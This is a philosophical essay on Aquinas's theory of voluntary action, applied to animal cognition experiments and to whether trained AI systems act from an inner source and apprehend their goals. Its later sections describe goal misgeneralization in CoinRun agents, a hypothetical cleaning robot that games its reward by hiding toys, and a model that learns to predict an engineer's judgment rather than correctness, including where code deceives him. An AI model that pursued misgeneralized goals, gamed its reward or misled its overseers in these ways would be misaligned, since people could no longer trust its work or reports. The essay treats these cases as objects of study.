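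Even if the dog did reason by elimination, it would be reasoning about which road the stag had taken, and it could do that without being able to ask whether the stag was worth chasing. Someone who wanted to keep the middle category could therefore accept that the dog reasons in this way and still deny that it has mastery over its acts. Aquinas himself could not, because he held that inference of any kind belongs to reason and that will comes with reason, so a dog that inferred would also have a will.

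### Other medieval answers

Duns Scotus sided with Aquinas. He thought that a man who takes the shorter of two paths may have reasoned that it is quicker, but that a dog may take it from sense appetite alone. Gregory of Rimini was more willing to attribute varying judgments to animals, but even he said only that the hounds judge *as if* they were reasoning.

Roger Bacon, an English Franciscan of Aquinas's time, went further, citing a cat he said he had watched trying to catch fish in a large stone vessel. The cat failed at first because of the water. It then pulled out the stopper, let the water drain, and took the fish from the dry bottom. In Oelze's reconstruction, Bacon held that the cat brings many things together in its thinking for the sake of one end, much as one combines premises to reach a conclusion.

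Bacon still refused to call this reasoning, because the cat does not arrange its thoughts in the forms that logicians study, cannot tell by deliberation where its thinking starts and finishes, and is unaware that it is thinking. To account for the cat's thinking, he gave animals the cogitative power, which Aquinas reserved for human beings. Bacon's cat therefore orders means to an end without a rational soul, which is the possibility that Aquinas's argument from particulars failed to exclude.

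Albert the Great, Aquinas's teacher, attributed still more to animals. He credited monkeys with "imperfect argumentation". In Oelze's illustration, a monkey that has found one yellow, curved thing sweet goes after the next one. Albert ranked "pygmies", by which he meant a human-like species without reason, highest among nonhuman animals. He gave them a "shadow of reason" that lets them learn from experience and draw practical conclusions, but never general ones.

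In the fourteenth century, John Buridan described a dog that wants to reach its master but finds a large pit in the way. The dog takes a longer route around it, which Buridan says it would not do unless it reasoned that falling into the pit is not good. He was setting out a view he traced to the ancient commentator Alexander of Aphrodisias, that human and animal souls are both material and differ in complexity. On this view, dogs reason, but less subtly and less completely than people do. Nicole Oresme similarly described cognition as rising by degrees from shellfish to apes to humans. Treating the human soul as wholly material raised a theological problem, because such a soul is hard to think of as immortal.

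The detour round the pit does not seem to require Buridan's conclusion. An animal that perceives the pit as dangerous and its master as attractive could go round the pit towards its master without a premise about falling. Bacon's cat is harder to explain this way, because a stopper is neither attractive nor dangerous to a cat. If the story is true and the cat didn't succeed by luck, the stopper mattered to it only because of the fish.

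### Does reason change the powers that humans share with animals?

Vogler (2019), in *The Intellectual Animal*, thinks it can be misleading to compare a human act with an animal act and ask what the animal's version lacks, as the discussion has done so far. She develops the philosopher Matthew Boyle's criticism of "additive" theories, which hold that humans have the same perception and desire as other animals, plus a capacity to step back and reflect. She finds in Aquinas a "transformative" view, on which reason changes perception and desire themselves, so that a human's differ in kind from a dog's.

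Her case rests on Aquinas's metaphysics. He held that a living thing has one soul, which organises all its parts and activities. In a human being, the soul that reasons is therefore the same one that sees and gets hungry, not a rational soul added on top of an animal one. Aquinas's distinction between animals' estimative power and its human counterpart, which compares cases, is then one example of a difference found throughout human psychology.

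Vogler does not conclude that animals are simple. She stresses a passage in *De veritate* where Aquinas says that the estimative power belongs to animals in so far as they share a little in reason. He says much the same about an animal's readiness to leave a pleasure and fight for a victory. Following Aristotle, he also ranks animals by how they learn. Some stay in one place and have no memory. Others remember, and so can make some provision for the future. The highest can learn from instruction as well, which he thought required hearing. (He supposed that bees were deaf and therefore untrainable.)

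If Vogler is right, we cannot work out what a dog's mind is like by subtracting reason from a human mind, and we should not expect a sharp boundary in behaviour. A person who snatches a hand from a hot pan may do what an ape would do, but the person can go on to ask whether the pan was worth saving. But if different powers can produce similar performances, comparing performances is less informative. An ape that matches a child on some task may or may not share the child's power.

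### Jays, apes and monkeys

Modern experimenters face the same problem as Aquinas, but they can control the situation an animal faces. *Approaching Other Animals with Caution* gives the example of Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the crow family that hides over 30,000 pine seeds a year and retrieves them over six months. Some of its relatives hide food differently when a bird that steals is nearby. Finding the seeds again takes an enormous memory, but a bird could have an inborn tendency to hide seeds in autumn without any thought of winter.

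Raby, Alexis and colleagues (2007), in *Planning for the Future by Western Scrub-Jays*, tried to separate the two. They kept jays in a cage with a room at either end. Each bird spent three mornings in one room, where it got breakfast, and three in the other, where it got none. Until then, pine nuts came only as powder, which the birds couldn't store. Then one evening the researchers gave them whole nuts and places to hide them in both rooms. The jays hid about three times as many in the room without breakfast. In another experiment, each room offered a different breakfast, and the birds tended to stock each room with the food that room didn't serve.

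The birds had never been rewarded for storing nuts in the hungry room, so ordinary reinforcement of that act can't explain the result. A sceptic can still say that jays are disposed to hide food wherever they remember being hungry. That wouldn't explain the result with the two breakfasts, since the birds ate in both rooms, but a further disposition to spread each kind of food around would explain it.

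This reply works less well for tool-saving, because apes have no instinct for storing food that could explain it. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes Save Tools for Future Use*, taught five bonobos and five orangutans to get food out of an apparatus with a tool. They then blocked the apparatus and laid out two suitable tools and six useless ones. The ape had to leave for a waiting room, and the keepers cleared away whatever it left behind. An hour later it could return to the apparatus, but it could get the food only if it had taken a suitable tool with it and brought it back. The apes did this more often than expected by chance, though they also failed often. Two of them succeeded after a delay of 14 hours.

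Lind (2018), in *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?*, argues that the apes needn't have thought about the next day. He simulated a learner with no representation of the future. This learner comes to value whatever regularly precedes food, and then whatever precedes that. The simulation reproduced the main results of the ape study and of a similar one with ravens when it was run through versions of both. The apes had learned in training that the right tool comes before food, so they may have carried it off because it had become attractive to them.

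De Haan favours explanations of this kind as long as they account best for what animals do. They also fit Aquinas's view, since a tool that has become attractive through remembered success is very close to what he meant by a thing that the estimative power perceives as useful. The planning explanation is harder to reconcile with it. If an ape takes a stick *because* it will need it tomorrow, it relates a means to an end, and Aquinas was wrong to deny that any animal can. But this wouldn't show that the ape can ask whether the food is worth the wait. The middle category would then be wider than Aquinas described, because it would include animals that plan but still lack mastery.

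In *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember*, Hampton (2001) showed two monkeys an image and, after a delay, often let them choose whether to take a memory test on it. A correct answer earned a favourite food and a wrong one earned nothing, while declining the test always earned a less attractive food. On some trials the monkeys had to take the test. Both were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take, which suggests that they declined when their memory was poor.

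Aquinas said that an animal cannot judge its own judgment, but these monkeys appear to act on something like an estimate of how good their judgment is. He could answer that a weak memory feels different from a strong one, and that a monkey can learn to take the safe food when its memory feels weak, as it might learn to respond to a light. That is a reasonable answer, but he would be conceding that an animal's awareness of its own state can govern what it does. The monkeys had no chance to show whether they could also examine the grounds of a judgment, as mastery requires.

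Conrad (2019), in *The Rational Animal and Modern Science*, considers the harder case of apes that learn to use symbols. He points out that they do so under conditions that human scientists have set up, and that their symbol use is not linguistic in the way human speech is. He therefore thinks it is still an open question whether even apes remain confined to a finite variety of goods within their environment. But the experimental conditions could also suggest that apes are less confined, because an ape that succeeds at a task with no counterpart in the forest has gone beyond the situations its nature prepared it for, even if the reward is still food.

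De Haan is more definite, because he ties the line to language. Aquinas never says that an agent needs language to reason about what to do, but De Haan thinks later philosophers, including Alasdair MacIntyre, have established that it does. On this view, an animal without language may learn, select, plan a little and disobey its trainer, but it still cannot question its goal. This makes Aquinas's position easier to test. De Haan's version would be wrong if a creature without language gave up something it wanted because it had found a fault in its own reasons, but no jay, ape or monkey in these experiments did that.

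## Can a made thing have the source of its acts within itself?

Aquinas holds that a voluntary act requires a source within the agent and some knowledge of the end. Nobody in these disputes doubted that a jay's movements come from the jay, but with an AI system the question of source has to be settled first. A Thomist can argue that AI fails the first requirement because people built it and gave it whatever it aims at. If so, we don't need to ask what the system knows to conclude that its acts are not voluntary.

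Aquinas often compared made things with natural ones, so there are texts to go on. They support this argument less than one might expect.

### The arrow, the clock and the timbers

In CCEL's *Whether it is proper to the rational nature to act*, Aquinas asks whether only rational beings act for an end. He answers that every agent does, but in one of two ways. A man moves himself to his end, whereas an arrow reaches its target because an archer directs it. A machine clearly seems to act in the second way, but according to Aquinas, so do animals. He writes that whatever lacks reason tends to its end "as directed or led by another", whether or not it apprehends that end. He compares all irrational nature to an instrument that God uses.

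A few questions later, in the article on the voluntary, he says that animals move themselves. The two statements are compatible if directing oneself to an end requires more than moving oneself there. The dog moves itself to the meat, but it did not set meat as its end. So for Aquinas a thing can be another's instrument, with an end it did not set, and still have the source of its acts within it. Anyone who excludes AI because it is a tool for somebody else's purposes needs a further reason that doesn't also exclude dogs.

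Aquinas's comparison of the hound at the crossroads to a clock raises the same difficulty. In the article on choice that New Advent reproduces, he bases the comparison on the rule that a movement shows the power of whatever caused it, so a thing set in motion by reason will show the order of reason even if it has no reason itself. This rule applies to software as much as to hounds. But it can't be a reason to deny that something has an inner source of its acts, since Aquinas thought the hound had one.

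The shipbuilder example comes from Aquinas's commentary on Aristotle's *Physics* (online at isidore.co as *The Principles of Natural Science*). Some people had argued that because nature does not deliberate, it does not act for an end. Aquinas follows Aristotle in replying that accomplished craftsmen don't deliberate either. A practised writer does not consider how to shape each letter, and a harpist who stopped to think about every chord would look like a beginner. People deliberate when they haven't settled the means, and nature's means are already settled. The only difference between nature and art seems to be that nature is inside the thing it works on. If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, Aquinas says, nature would make the ship just as art does. He therefore calls nature a divine art impressed on things, as though a shipbuilder could give timbers the power to move themselves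 into the form of a ship.

Aquinas meant this to describe things like oaks and spiders. But it also implies that a human maker would have to put the art into the material to produce something with a source of its acts within itself. Shipbuilders can't do that, but it is less clear whether people who train AI systems can.

### Knives, beds and computers

Aquinas's case against the ordinary artifact rests on a definition from earlier in the same commentary. Nature is a source of motion and rest in the thing to which it belongs primarily, in itself and not by accident. A knife that slips off a table contains the source of its fall, but it falls because it is iron and not because it is a knife. A doctor who cures himself also has the source of his recovery inside him, but only because the patient happens to be a doctor.

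Aquinas also discusses an example that Aristotle took from Antiphon, an earlier Greek thinker. If a buried wooden bed sprouted, wood would come up, not another bed. Antiphon concluded that a thing's matter is its real nature and that every form is a passing condition of that matter. Aquinas rejects this as a general theory, because human beings come from human beings, but he accepts it for beds. A computer seems like the bed. If someone erases its program, the chips are still chips, and nothing about silicon inclines it to play chess rather than keep accounts.

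Thomists state the point in terms of substance. A *substance*, such as a dog or an oak, exists in its own right as one thing of a certain kind, and its *substantial form* makes it that kind of thing. An artifact has only an *accidental form*, an arrangement that somebody has imposed on materials that have their own natures.

But what makes a dog more of a unity than a computer? Marmodoro and Page (2016), in *Aquinas on Forms, Substances and Artifacts*, observe that Aquinas distinguishes sharply between substances and artifacts but never explicitly explains the distinction. They review several attempts to explain it. Eleonore Stump, a philosopher who has written widely on Aquinas, suggests that a substance has properties and powers beyond the sum of those its constituents have separately. Marmodoro and Page object that this criterion is too broad, because a computer also has such powers, as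 did the compass and the astrolabe of Aquinas's time. Stump herself noticed that styrofoam, which people designed, seems closer to water than to an axe in this respect.

Edward Feser, another contemporary Thomist, focuses on purposes instead. In a passage that Marmodoro and Page quote, he holds that the "specifically watch-like, knife-like, etc. tendencies" of a watch or a knife are extrinsic to it. People want the metal in a watch to tell the time, but the metal itself has no tendency to do so. By contrast, an acorn's tendency to become an oak is its own. Applied to AI, this would mean that answering questions or winning at chess is something people want from the electronics, which have no such tendency of their own.

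Marmodoro and Page propose that a substantial form "descends" into a thing and makes every part of it, down to the matter, what it is. A table's form, by contrast, leaves the wood as wood, and the table depends on the wood for part of what makes it this one thing. On this account, a computer could have any number of surprising powers and still not be a substance.

Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, applies this kind of metaphysics to AI. He classes AI systems as "sophisticated aggregates of parts", with more or less accidental unity, and calls their pursuit of goals "teleonomy". The biologist Ernst Mayr favoured this word for behaviour that a program directs. Tabaczek contrasts teleonomy with the goal-directedness that natural things have from within.

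The word is an odd choice for drawing that contrast. Mayr applied it to living things, and in a passage Tabaczek quotes, he says that an individual's purposive action, so far as it depends on its genetic code, is no more or less purposive than a programmed computer's. If Mayr was right, running on a program does not distinguish the computer from the dog, so Tabaczek has to rely on his further claims that somebody imposed the computer's program from outside and that the computer is not one thing in the way a dog is. The claim about unity is much better than the claim about outside imposition.

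### Among the inanimate bodies

*Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Scherz and Green, 2025) presents the conclusions of the AI Research Group, North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists whom the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture brought together. The group says that when an autonomous car turns into a side road or a language model gives advice, it acts according to its programming, even if nobody can easily trace the act to particular code or data. Developers decide what the system optimises, which algorithms it runs and what data it learns from. The group concludes that AI systems resemble what Aquinas calls inanimate bodies of nature, which act "always, or nearly always, in the same way" and so as to get the best result. This would place AI below animals, at the same level as a falling stone.

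Inanimate natural bodies, such as a falling stone, do have an inner source of movement. If AI systems really were like them, they would meet the condition that Tabaczek and Feser think artifacts fail. The group probably didn't intend to concede this, since it also stresses that developers determine everything about the system.

Regular behaviour doesn't put AI below animals either. Aquinas says that swallows and spiders always act in the same way, which is also true of stones. It may be less true of AI than of spiders or stones, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

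To place AI below spiders, the group needs its separate claim that an AI system has no inner life and "knows not what it does". That is about knowledge of the end and not about the source of movement. (The group also says that an AI system settles only means and never ends, which again has to do with what it knows.)

Scherz and Green's discussion of Kant bears more closely on the inner source. Kant thought that a machine has only a "motive force", whereas a living thing also has a "formative force" by which it organises its own materials. A deer turns the grass it eats into its own body, and a computer does nothing similar. Someone can accept this difference without believing in substantial forms, but it is less clear that the difference matters to voluntariness. If a deer could no longer grow or heal but could still see a pool and walk to it, the walk would seem to come from the deer as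 much as before. A Thomist would answer that the deer's walking and healing both come from a single soul, so we can't take one away and keep the other as it was. But then the inner source again depends on the deer's unity, and the formative force is a sign of that unity.

### Being made is not the obstacle

Tabaczek acknowledges that AI systems may come to do things that nobody specified. He describes a hypothetical program for editing and correcting text, which starts with the words in a general dictionary. It might begin of its own accord to recognise words the dictionary lacks, or to pick up patterns in irregular verbs that its users type. He grants that such new dispositions could look like a rudimentary form of the goal-directedness Aristotle found in nature. But he replies that they still derive from the goals that engineers introduced, and that an AI system is still an aggregate.

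The reply about engineers doesn't succeed on Aquinas's principles. Aquinas accepts that a voluntary act can have an outside cause, because an inner source can be first in its own kind of movement while something outside moves it in another way (in the article reproduced by New Advent). By the same reasoning, building a model and the model's selecting its next action are changes of different kinds, so the fact that engineers come first in the building doesn't settle what comes first in the acting. Aquinas has to allow something like this, since he thinks that God made everything in nature and that nature still has its own inner sources.

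Aquinas also accepts that human beings can make natural things. An objector in CCEL's *Whether the substantial form of the bread remains in this sacrament* argues that bread is artificial and so has only an accidental form. Aquinas replies that nothing prevents art from making a thing with a substantial form, "as frogs and serpents can be produced by art". Art does this through natural powers, not its own. A baker mixes flour and water, and the power of the fire then produces the substantial form of bread.

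The examples are dated (Marmodoro and Page explain that the makers of the frogs are magicians), but the principle has broad implications. A frog produced by art would still be an animal, so it would see a fly, want it and jump, as any frog does, and its act would be imperfectly voluntary. For Aquinas, then, a made thing can have the source of its acts within itself if it is the right sort of thing.

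Sheepdogs are a less exotic case. People have bred them over many generations to round up sheep for farmers. The purpose was the breeders', yet nobody thinks the urge to herd belongs to the breeders rather than to the dog. Sheepdogs and frogs by art also raise a problem for Feser's test. If a tendency is extrinsic whenever someone produced it for a purpose, the sheepdog's herding is extrinsic. If such a tendency isn't always extrinsic, we need a way to tell which designed tendencies have become a thing's own, and Marmodoro and Page complain that Feser's account gives no guidance about the frogs.

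The European Conservative's *Artificial Intelligence and Christian Culture* uses the example of bread to discuss when an AI system could be a substance. A house isn't a substance because its wood, stone and metal keep their own forms, and the house tends to fall back into those materials. To form a substance, they would have to lose those forms and become something new, as hydrogen and oxygen do in water. An AI system could therefore be a substance if its structure came from natural processes in its parts, with some added force such as heat. The essay suggests organic or quantum computers as possible cases.

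Quantum computers seem a poor candidate, because unusual physics inside a component doesn't make the assembled machine one thing, any more than a magnet makes a compass one thing. Ordinary chips are also made using heat, and a Thomist might well agree that a silicon crystal is a substance, but its natural tendencies are those of silicon, whatever program it runs. Living cells are more promising because they already have natures of their own, although a Thomist would still have to ask whether a dish of cells wired to a circuit is one organism or many.

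The same essay treats AI systems as artifacts in the old sense of "art", which covered everything from carpentry to painting. Its main concern is what such artifacts produce. A teacher has to infer a student's concepts from what the student writes and says. Once a machine can write equally good essays, an essay is no longer good evidence of thought. This is the same point Aquinas makes about the clock, and it does not settle the source of the machine's movement.

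### What training leaves in a model

In the first article of *Question Twenty-Two* of *De veritate* (isidore.co), Aquinas contrasts an arrow, which only gets a push, with a stone, whose heaviness is its own. He adds that natural things are "not merely led" to their ends, because they contribute something through a principle implanted in them. Is training an AI system more like shooting an arrow or making a stone heavy?

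Training an AI model is more like making a stone heavy than like shooting an arrow. The numbers that training adjusted remain after the engineers have finished, and they affect what the model does in situations that no engineer considered, much as a stone is heavy wherever one drops it. A toy aeroplane that someone steers by radio is closer to the arrow.

The engineers also didn't write these dispositions down. A clockmaker can give a reason for how each wheel is cut. People who train a model choose the data, the procedure and the reward, but they don't choose the model's individual parameters, and they often learn what it is disposed to do only by trying it. So Scherz and Green's claim that the developers determine what constrains an AI system is true of the procedure and the materials but misleading about the result.

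A further difficulty comes from Aquinas's claim, in the same article of *De veritate*, that a thing directed by another is inclined to whatever its director intends, as an arrow heads for the archer's target. Suppose that engineers train a cleaning robot with a reward for clear floors, and it comes to push toys under the sofa every day, which none of them intended. A Thomist can call this an error of art. In his commentary on the *Physics*, Aquinas says that failures such as a doctor's prescribing the wrong medicine count as errors only because the art has an end that they miss. But earlier in that commentary he also argues that what happens always or for the most part does not happen by chance, and so happens for an end. By that argument the robot pushes toys under the sofa for an end, but since the engineers did not intend this, it is unclear whose end it is.

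A clock with a badly cut wheel loses ten minutes every day, and nobody supposes that it has a goal of its own. The same could be said of the robot if it is equally rigid. The comparison is weaker if the robot goes round a chair to reach the sofa, and uses the bed when someone has moved the sofa. Its behaviour is then organised around getting toys out of sight, and the explanation is the state that training left in the model, rather than the engineers' intentions or the nature of silicon and plastic.

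This is a fairly strong reason to say that the robot has a direction of its own in some sense, but not a reason to think it is a substance. A disposition can last for years and surprise everyone and still be an arrangement of parts, as when the timbers of an old house settle into a shape no builder planned.

### Location and unity

Much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the word "within". In one sense, a source is within a thing if the cause of the thing's movement is *located* there. In the other, the *unity* sense, the source must belong to the thing as a single natural substance.

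| Case | Is the cause located inside? | Does it belong to the whole as one substance? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow in flight | No, for Aquinas it is in the archer | No |
| Falling knife | Yes | No, the knife falls as iron |
| Running clock | Yes, in its weights or spring | No |
| Trained AI system | Yes, in the program and the trained numbers | No, according to Tabaczek |
| Frog made by art | Yes | Yes |

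If an inner source is simply one located inside the thing that acts, AI systems have one, and so do clocks. Some cases are less clear, because an AI agent may keep its notes on one computer and run on another, and it usually starts work when a user gives it a task. But an outside trigger doesn't rule out an inner source, since Aquinas's lion also starts moving when it sees a stag. A task supplies the goal as well as the trigger, yet when a servant carries out an order, the source of his movement is still inside him. If the definition requires only location, it excludes very little, and whether an AI system acts voluntarily depends on whether it has any knowledge of its end. If it has none, it belongs in the same category as a falling stone, which is roughly where the AI Research Group puts it.

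In the unity sense, an AI system lacks even the natural inclination that a stone has. Its copper and silicon have natural tendencies, but the system as such has none. Tabaczek remarks that one could ascribe appetite to AI in the very broad sense of an inclination to what accords with a thing's nature, but on his own account an aggregate has no nature of its own. The system's movement isn't violent in Aquinas's sense either, because violence goes against a thing's inner inclination, and the system has none. It therefore has no place on the scale that runs from the thrown stone to the human being. Its movement would have to count as artificial, and the definition of the voluntary would exclude it whatever the system did.

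Aquinas almost certainly meant the unity sense. He says that the natural and the voluntary share an inner source, and his definition of nature excludes the knife and the doctor who cures himself. In the article on violence, which New Advent includes with those on the voluntary, he says that when an animal moves against its body's natural inclination, as a heavy animal does when it leaps, the movement isn't natural to the body but is, in a way, natural to the animal, which moves according to its appetite. The whole animal has an inclination that its material lacks. A drone also rises against the weight of its plastic, but a Thomist will say that its motors just overpower that weight, as an arm overpowers the weight of a stone it throws.

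Someone who doesn't believe in substantial forms has no reason to see a deep difference there. A leaping deer's muscles also overcome its weight. Scherz and Green are right that the line is hard to draw for a materialist, who thinks that animals and machines are no more than the matter that composes them. A materialist can still say that a deer is more closely integrated than a drone, but that is a difference of degree, and engineers could narrow it.

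For Thomists, the argument from unity is sound, but it can't settle the matter before we ask whether an AI system knows anything. Aquinas holds that only a living substance can perceive, so if we already know that an AI system is an aggregate, it follows that it apprehends nothing. But if we had good evidence that it did apprehend something, it would equally follow that it was not an aggregate, and that its makers had produced a living substance from silicon, as Aquinas thought a magician could produce a frog. Tabaczek's argument that properly human powers need an immaterial soul doesn't rule this out, because imperfect voluntariness requires only the powers of an animal.

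## Does a trained AI system apprehend the goal it pursues?

An act is imperfectly voluntary only if its source lies within the agent and the agent apprehends what it is after, as a deer apprehends a pool.

A stone needs no apprehension because its inclination is fixed, whereas an animal has to pick out what is pleasant or useful. So we can ask whether an AI system's behaviour depends on some inner grasp of what its act will lead to and whether that result is worth having. If the system would act the same way whatever the result, there is nothing in it for "apprehension" to refer to.

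### A thermostat and two learners

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms and switches the heater off at twenty degrees. It keeps the room near that temperature even when someone opens a window or the sun comes in, and it adjusts at once if someone turns down the dial. But if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would leave it running indefinitely while the room got colder, because the strip only responds to temperature and nothing in the thermostat represents what the heater does.

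Systems that learn from reward are harder to classify. Researchers distinguish two kinds of learner, and *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses both to model choices. A "model-free" learner stores a value for each action and adjusts it according to the rewards that follow, without recording where the action leads. A "model-based" learner calculates an action's value by looking ahead, using stored information about which results follow which actions. A learner can also combine the two, with a weight from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based).

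The two kinds of learner can behave identically as long as nothing changes. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the value of a result without letting the learner discover the change by acting.

### Spoiling the reward

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food, and also gave them another type that didn't depend on pressing. They then conditioned one group to avoid the food it had worked for, and a control group to avoid the other food. When the rats returned to the lever, the first group pressed less than the control group. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite doesn't explain the difference.

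During the test, pressing the lever produced no food, so the rats never experienced pressing and getting something disgusting. If training had only strengthened a tendency to press, an aversion acquired elsewhere should have left that tendency unchanged. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) explains the usual conclusion that the rat has learned that pressing produces this food, and presses only if it currently values the food. Psychologists call the procedure *outcome devaluation*.

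Rats don't always pass the test. After long training, a rat may keep pressing for a pellet that it would refuse to eat, which Bouton calls a habit. Whether a habit forms depends on more than the amount of training. When a lever is available continuously, about 360 rewarded presses can create a habit. But when rats could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone, they still passed the test after more than a thousand rewarded presses. In further experiments with the tone, rats formed a habit when every tone brought a pellet, but not when only half of them did. Bouton suggests that an animal pays less attention to what it is doing once the reward becomes predictable.

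A rat that fails the outcome devaluation test still belongs in Aquinas's middle category, because it still sees the lever and would still reject the pellet. The test therefore measures whether an animal's grasp of the outcome controls a particular act, which is a narrower question than whether the animal apprehends anything.

### Ten against six

To calculate how two artificial learners differ, suppose that lever A delivers a pellet worth 10 and lever B a drink worth 6. Each learner has had long practice with both levers and always presses the one to which it assigns the higher value.

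The model-free learner stores one number, *Q*, for each lever. After every press it moves that number a tenth of the way towards the reward *r* it has just received:

Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q)

After training, its stored values are 10 for A and 6 for B. A's payoff then falls to 0. With r = 0, the rule gives 0.9Q, so each press of A reduces A's stored value by a tenth.

| Worthless presses of A so far | Stored value of A | Stored value of B | Next press |
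|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | A |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | A |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6 | A |
| 3 | 7.29 | 6 | A |
| 4 | 6.56 | 6 | A |
| 5 | 5.90 | 6 | B |

The learner prefers A until its fifth worthless press, when 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9 finally drops below 6.

The model-based learner stores what each lever delivers separately from what that thing is worth. Suppose the experimenters spoil the pellets somewhere away from the levers, so that the learner's value for a pellet drops from 10 to 0. At its next choice, the learner calculates that A delivers a pellet, that a pellet is worth nothing, and that B is therefore better. It switches to B without having to press A again first.

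This isn't really a difference in speed. If the model-free learner moved its number half of the way instead of a tenth, A would fall to 5 after one worthless press, and the learner would switch. But it would still need that press, because it has no record of pellets for the news to change. (The model-based learner needs the news too. If A stopped paying without warning, it would also have to press A to find out.)

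In the model-based learner, a representation of the outcome affects the act, independently of how often the act has been rewarded. Aquinas's account of animals has a similar structure. The beaten dog behaves differently towards its trainer because it now perceives him differently. The model-free learner is more like a falling stone, except that its tendency to act changes each time it acts.

But a programmer could write the model-based learner in about ten lines of code, typing in the words "pellet" and "drink" by hand, and hardly anyone would say that this code apprehends a drink. Passing the test shows that a system does more than repeat what was rewarded before, but not that it perceives anything.

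It is still a better test than whether behaviour suits its surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, ask for evidence that an animal acts from a belief about what its action will bring and a desire for that result. Without such evidence, they point out, we might also explain a sunflower's turning to the sun by beliefs and desires. They describe a pigeon that pecks at a small visual signal for food. When the experimenters make pecking cancel the food, the pigeon eventually stops. The food then returns, the signal becomes attractive again, and the pigeon resumes pecking and loses the food, in a cycle that can continue indefinitely. In a natural setting, approaching a sign of food would have looked sensible, and only the artificial arrangement showed that the pigeon wasn't pecking because pecking brought food.

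### The agent that ran past the coin

Changing the surroundings of some early AI agents also showed what they had learned. In the simple video game CoinRun, a character dodges enemies to collect a coin, which is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin. The agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze likewise went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

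*Goal misgeneralization* means that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The reward for the coin was sound, but collecting the coin and reaching the end coincided throughout training, so the reward couldn't favour one over the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect. Even if every training label is accurate, the model may learn to predict either which code is correct or what a human engineer would say, and these differ only when the code deceives the engineer.

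More varied training can prevent the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to produce an agent that collected them anywhere.

Reaching the end of the level may not have been the first agent's goal. The follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023) compared a trained agent with one that chose at random among moves to the right. The trained agent got the displaced coin in 59% of levels and the random one in 55.5%. The researchers thought this small advantage might come just from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. So perhaps the agent only has a tendency to go right, as a stone has a tendency to go down, although unlike a stone it avoids obstacles. If the agent apprehends anything, there is better evidence that it apprehends obstacles than that it apprehends a goal.

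More recent agents have shown something more like an appetite. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in mazes. Some agents were trained on one goal, and others on a second goal after the first. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, including shapes and a colour absent from training.

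The agents chose fairly consistently between two such objects, even though training had not rewarded any choice between them. Brown and Young scored each object using some of the pairs, and the scores predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After the second stage of training, agents were still drawn to features they had learned to pursue in the first, even when the second goal lacked those features.

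This resembles Aquinas's sense appetite, which extends to many things as long as they share what attracts the animal. But an agent with a stronger pull towards crosses than towards red things would rank them consistently even if it predicted nothing about reaching either. Brown and Young predict their agents' preferences quite well using only a few variables. To find out whether a grasp of the outcome governs these choices, someone would have to make crosses worthless without letting the agent discover this by reaching one.

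### Looking for the goal inside

Poor results can also mislead, because a system may fail at a task through lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) therefore measured goal-directedness relative to what a model is able to do. According to the summary in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026), goal-directedness was distinct from performance and carried over from one task to another. Arghal and colleagues examined a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

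Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not affect its performance. The model also fetched a key when a locked door blocked the way. But when they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

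The useless key illustrates word association just as well as it illustrates the estimative power, which picks things out as useful, and we can't tell from the behaviour which is at work.

The researchers trained small separate networks, called probes, to identify what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The probes got roughly 70% of squares right, and they tended to locate the agent and the goal to within about two steps, even on the largest grids. Other probes were trained to predict the agent's next moves. The best of them got the next five moves exactly right in 7% of cases, which is poor but far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

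The decoded maps also helped to explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This matters because an animal acts on how it perceives things, even when it perceives them wrongly. A lamb can mistakenly run from a sheep that looks like a wolf, but a stone cannot make such a mistake. If an agent goes the wrong way because it represents the goal in the wrong place, that is some evidence that it represents the goal's location.

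However, the evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests. On an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a mistaken move can match an inaccurate map by luck. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better overall than the decoded map. When the researchers altered the network's internal activity to shift the agent or the goal, the agent's moves changed only if the alteration covered every layer at once. The researchers leave open whether the decoded maps cause the moves.

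Stronger causal evidence comes from a very different task. In a March 2025 study at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", they found activity associated with "rabbit" before the model had begun the second line. The model writes roughly a word at a time, so it could in principle have found a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" activity led the model to end the line with "habit" instead, and adding activity for "green" led it to end with "green". Arghal and colleagues cite this among several studies in which models selected later output before producing what came in between.

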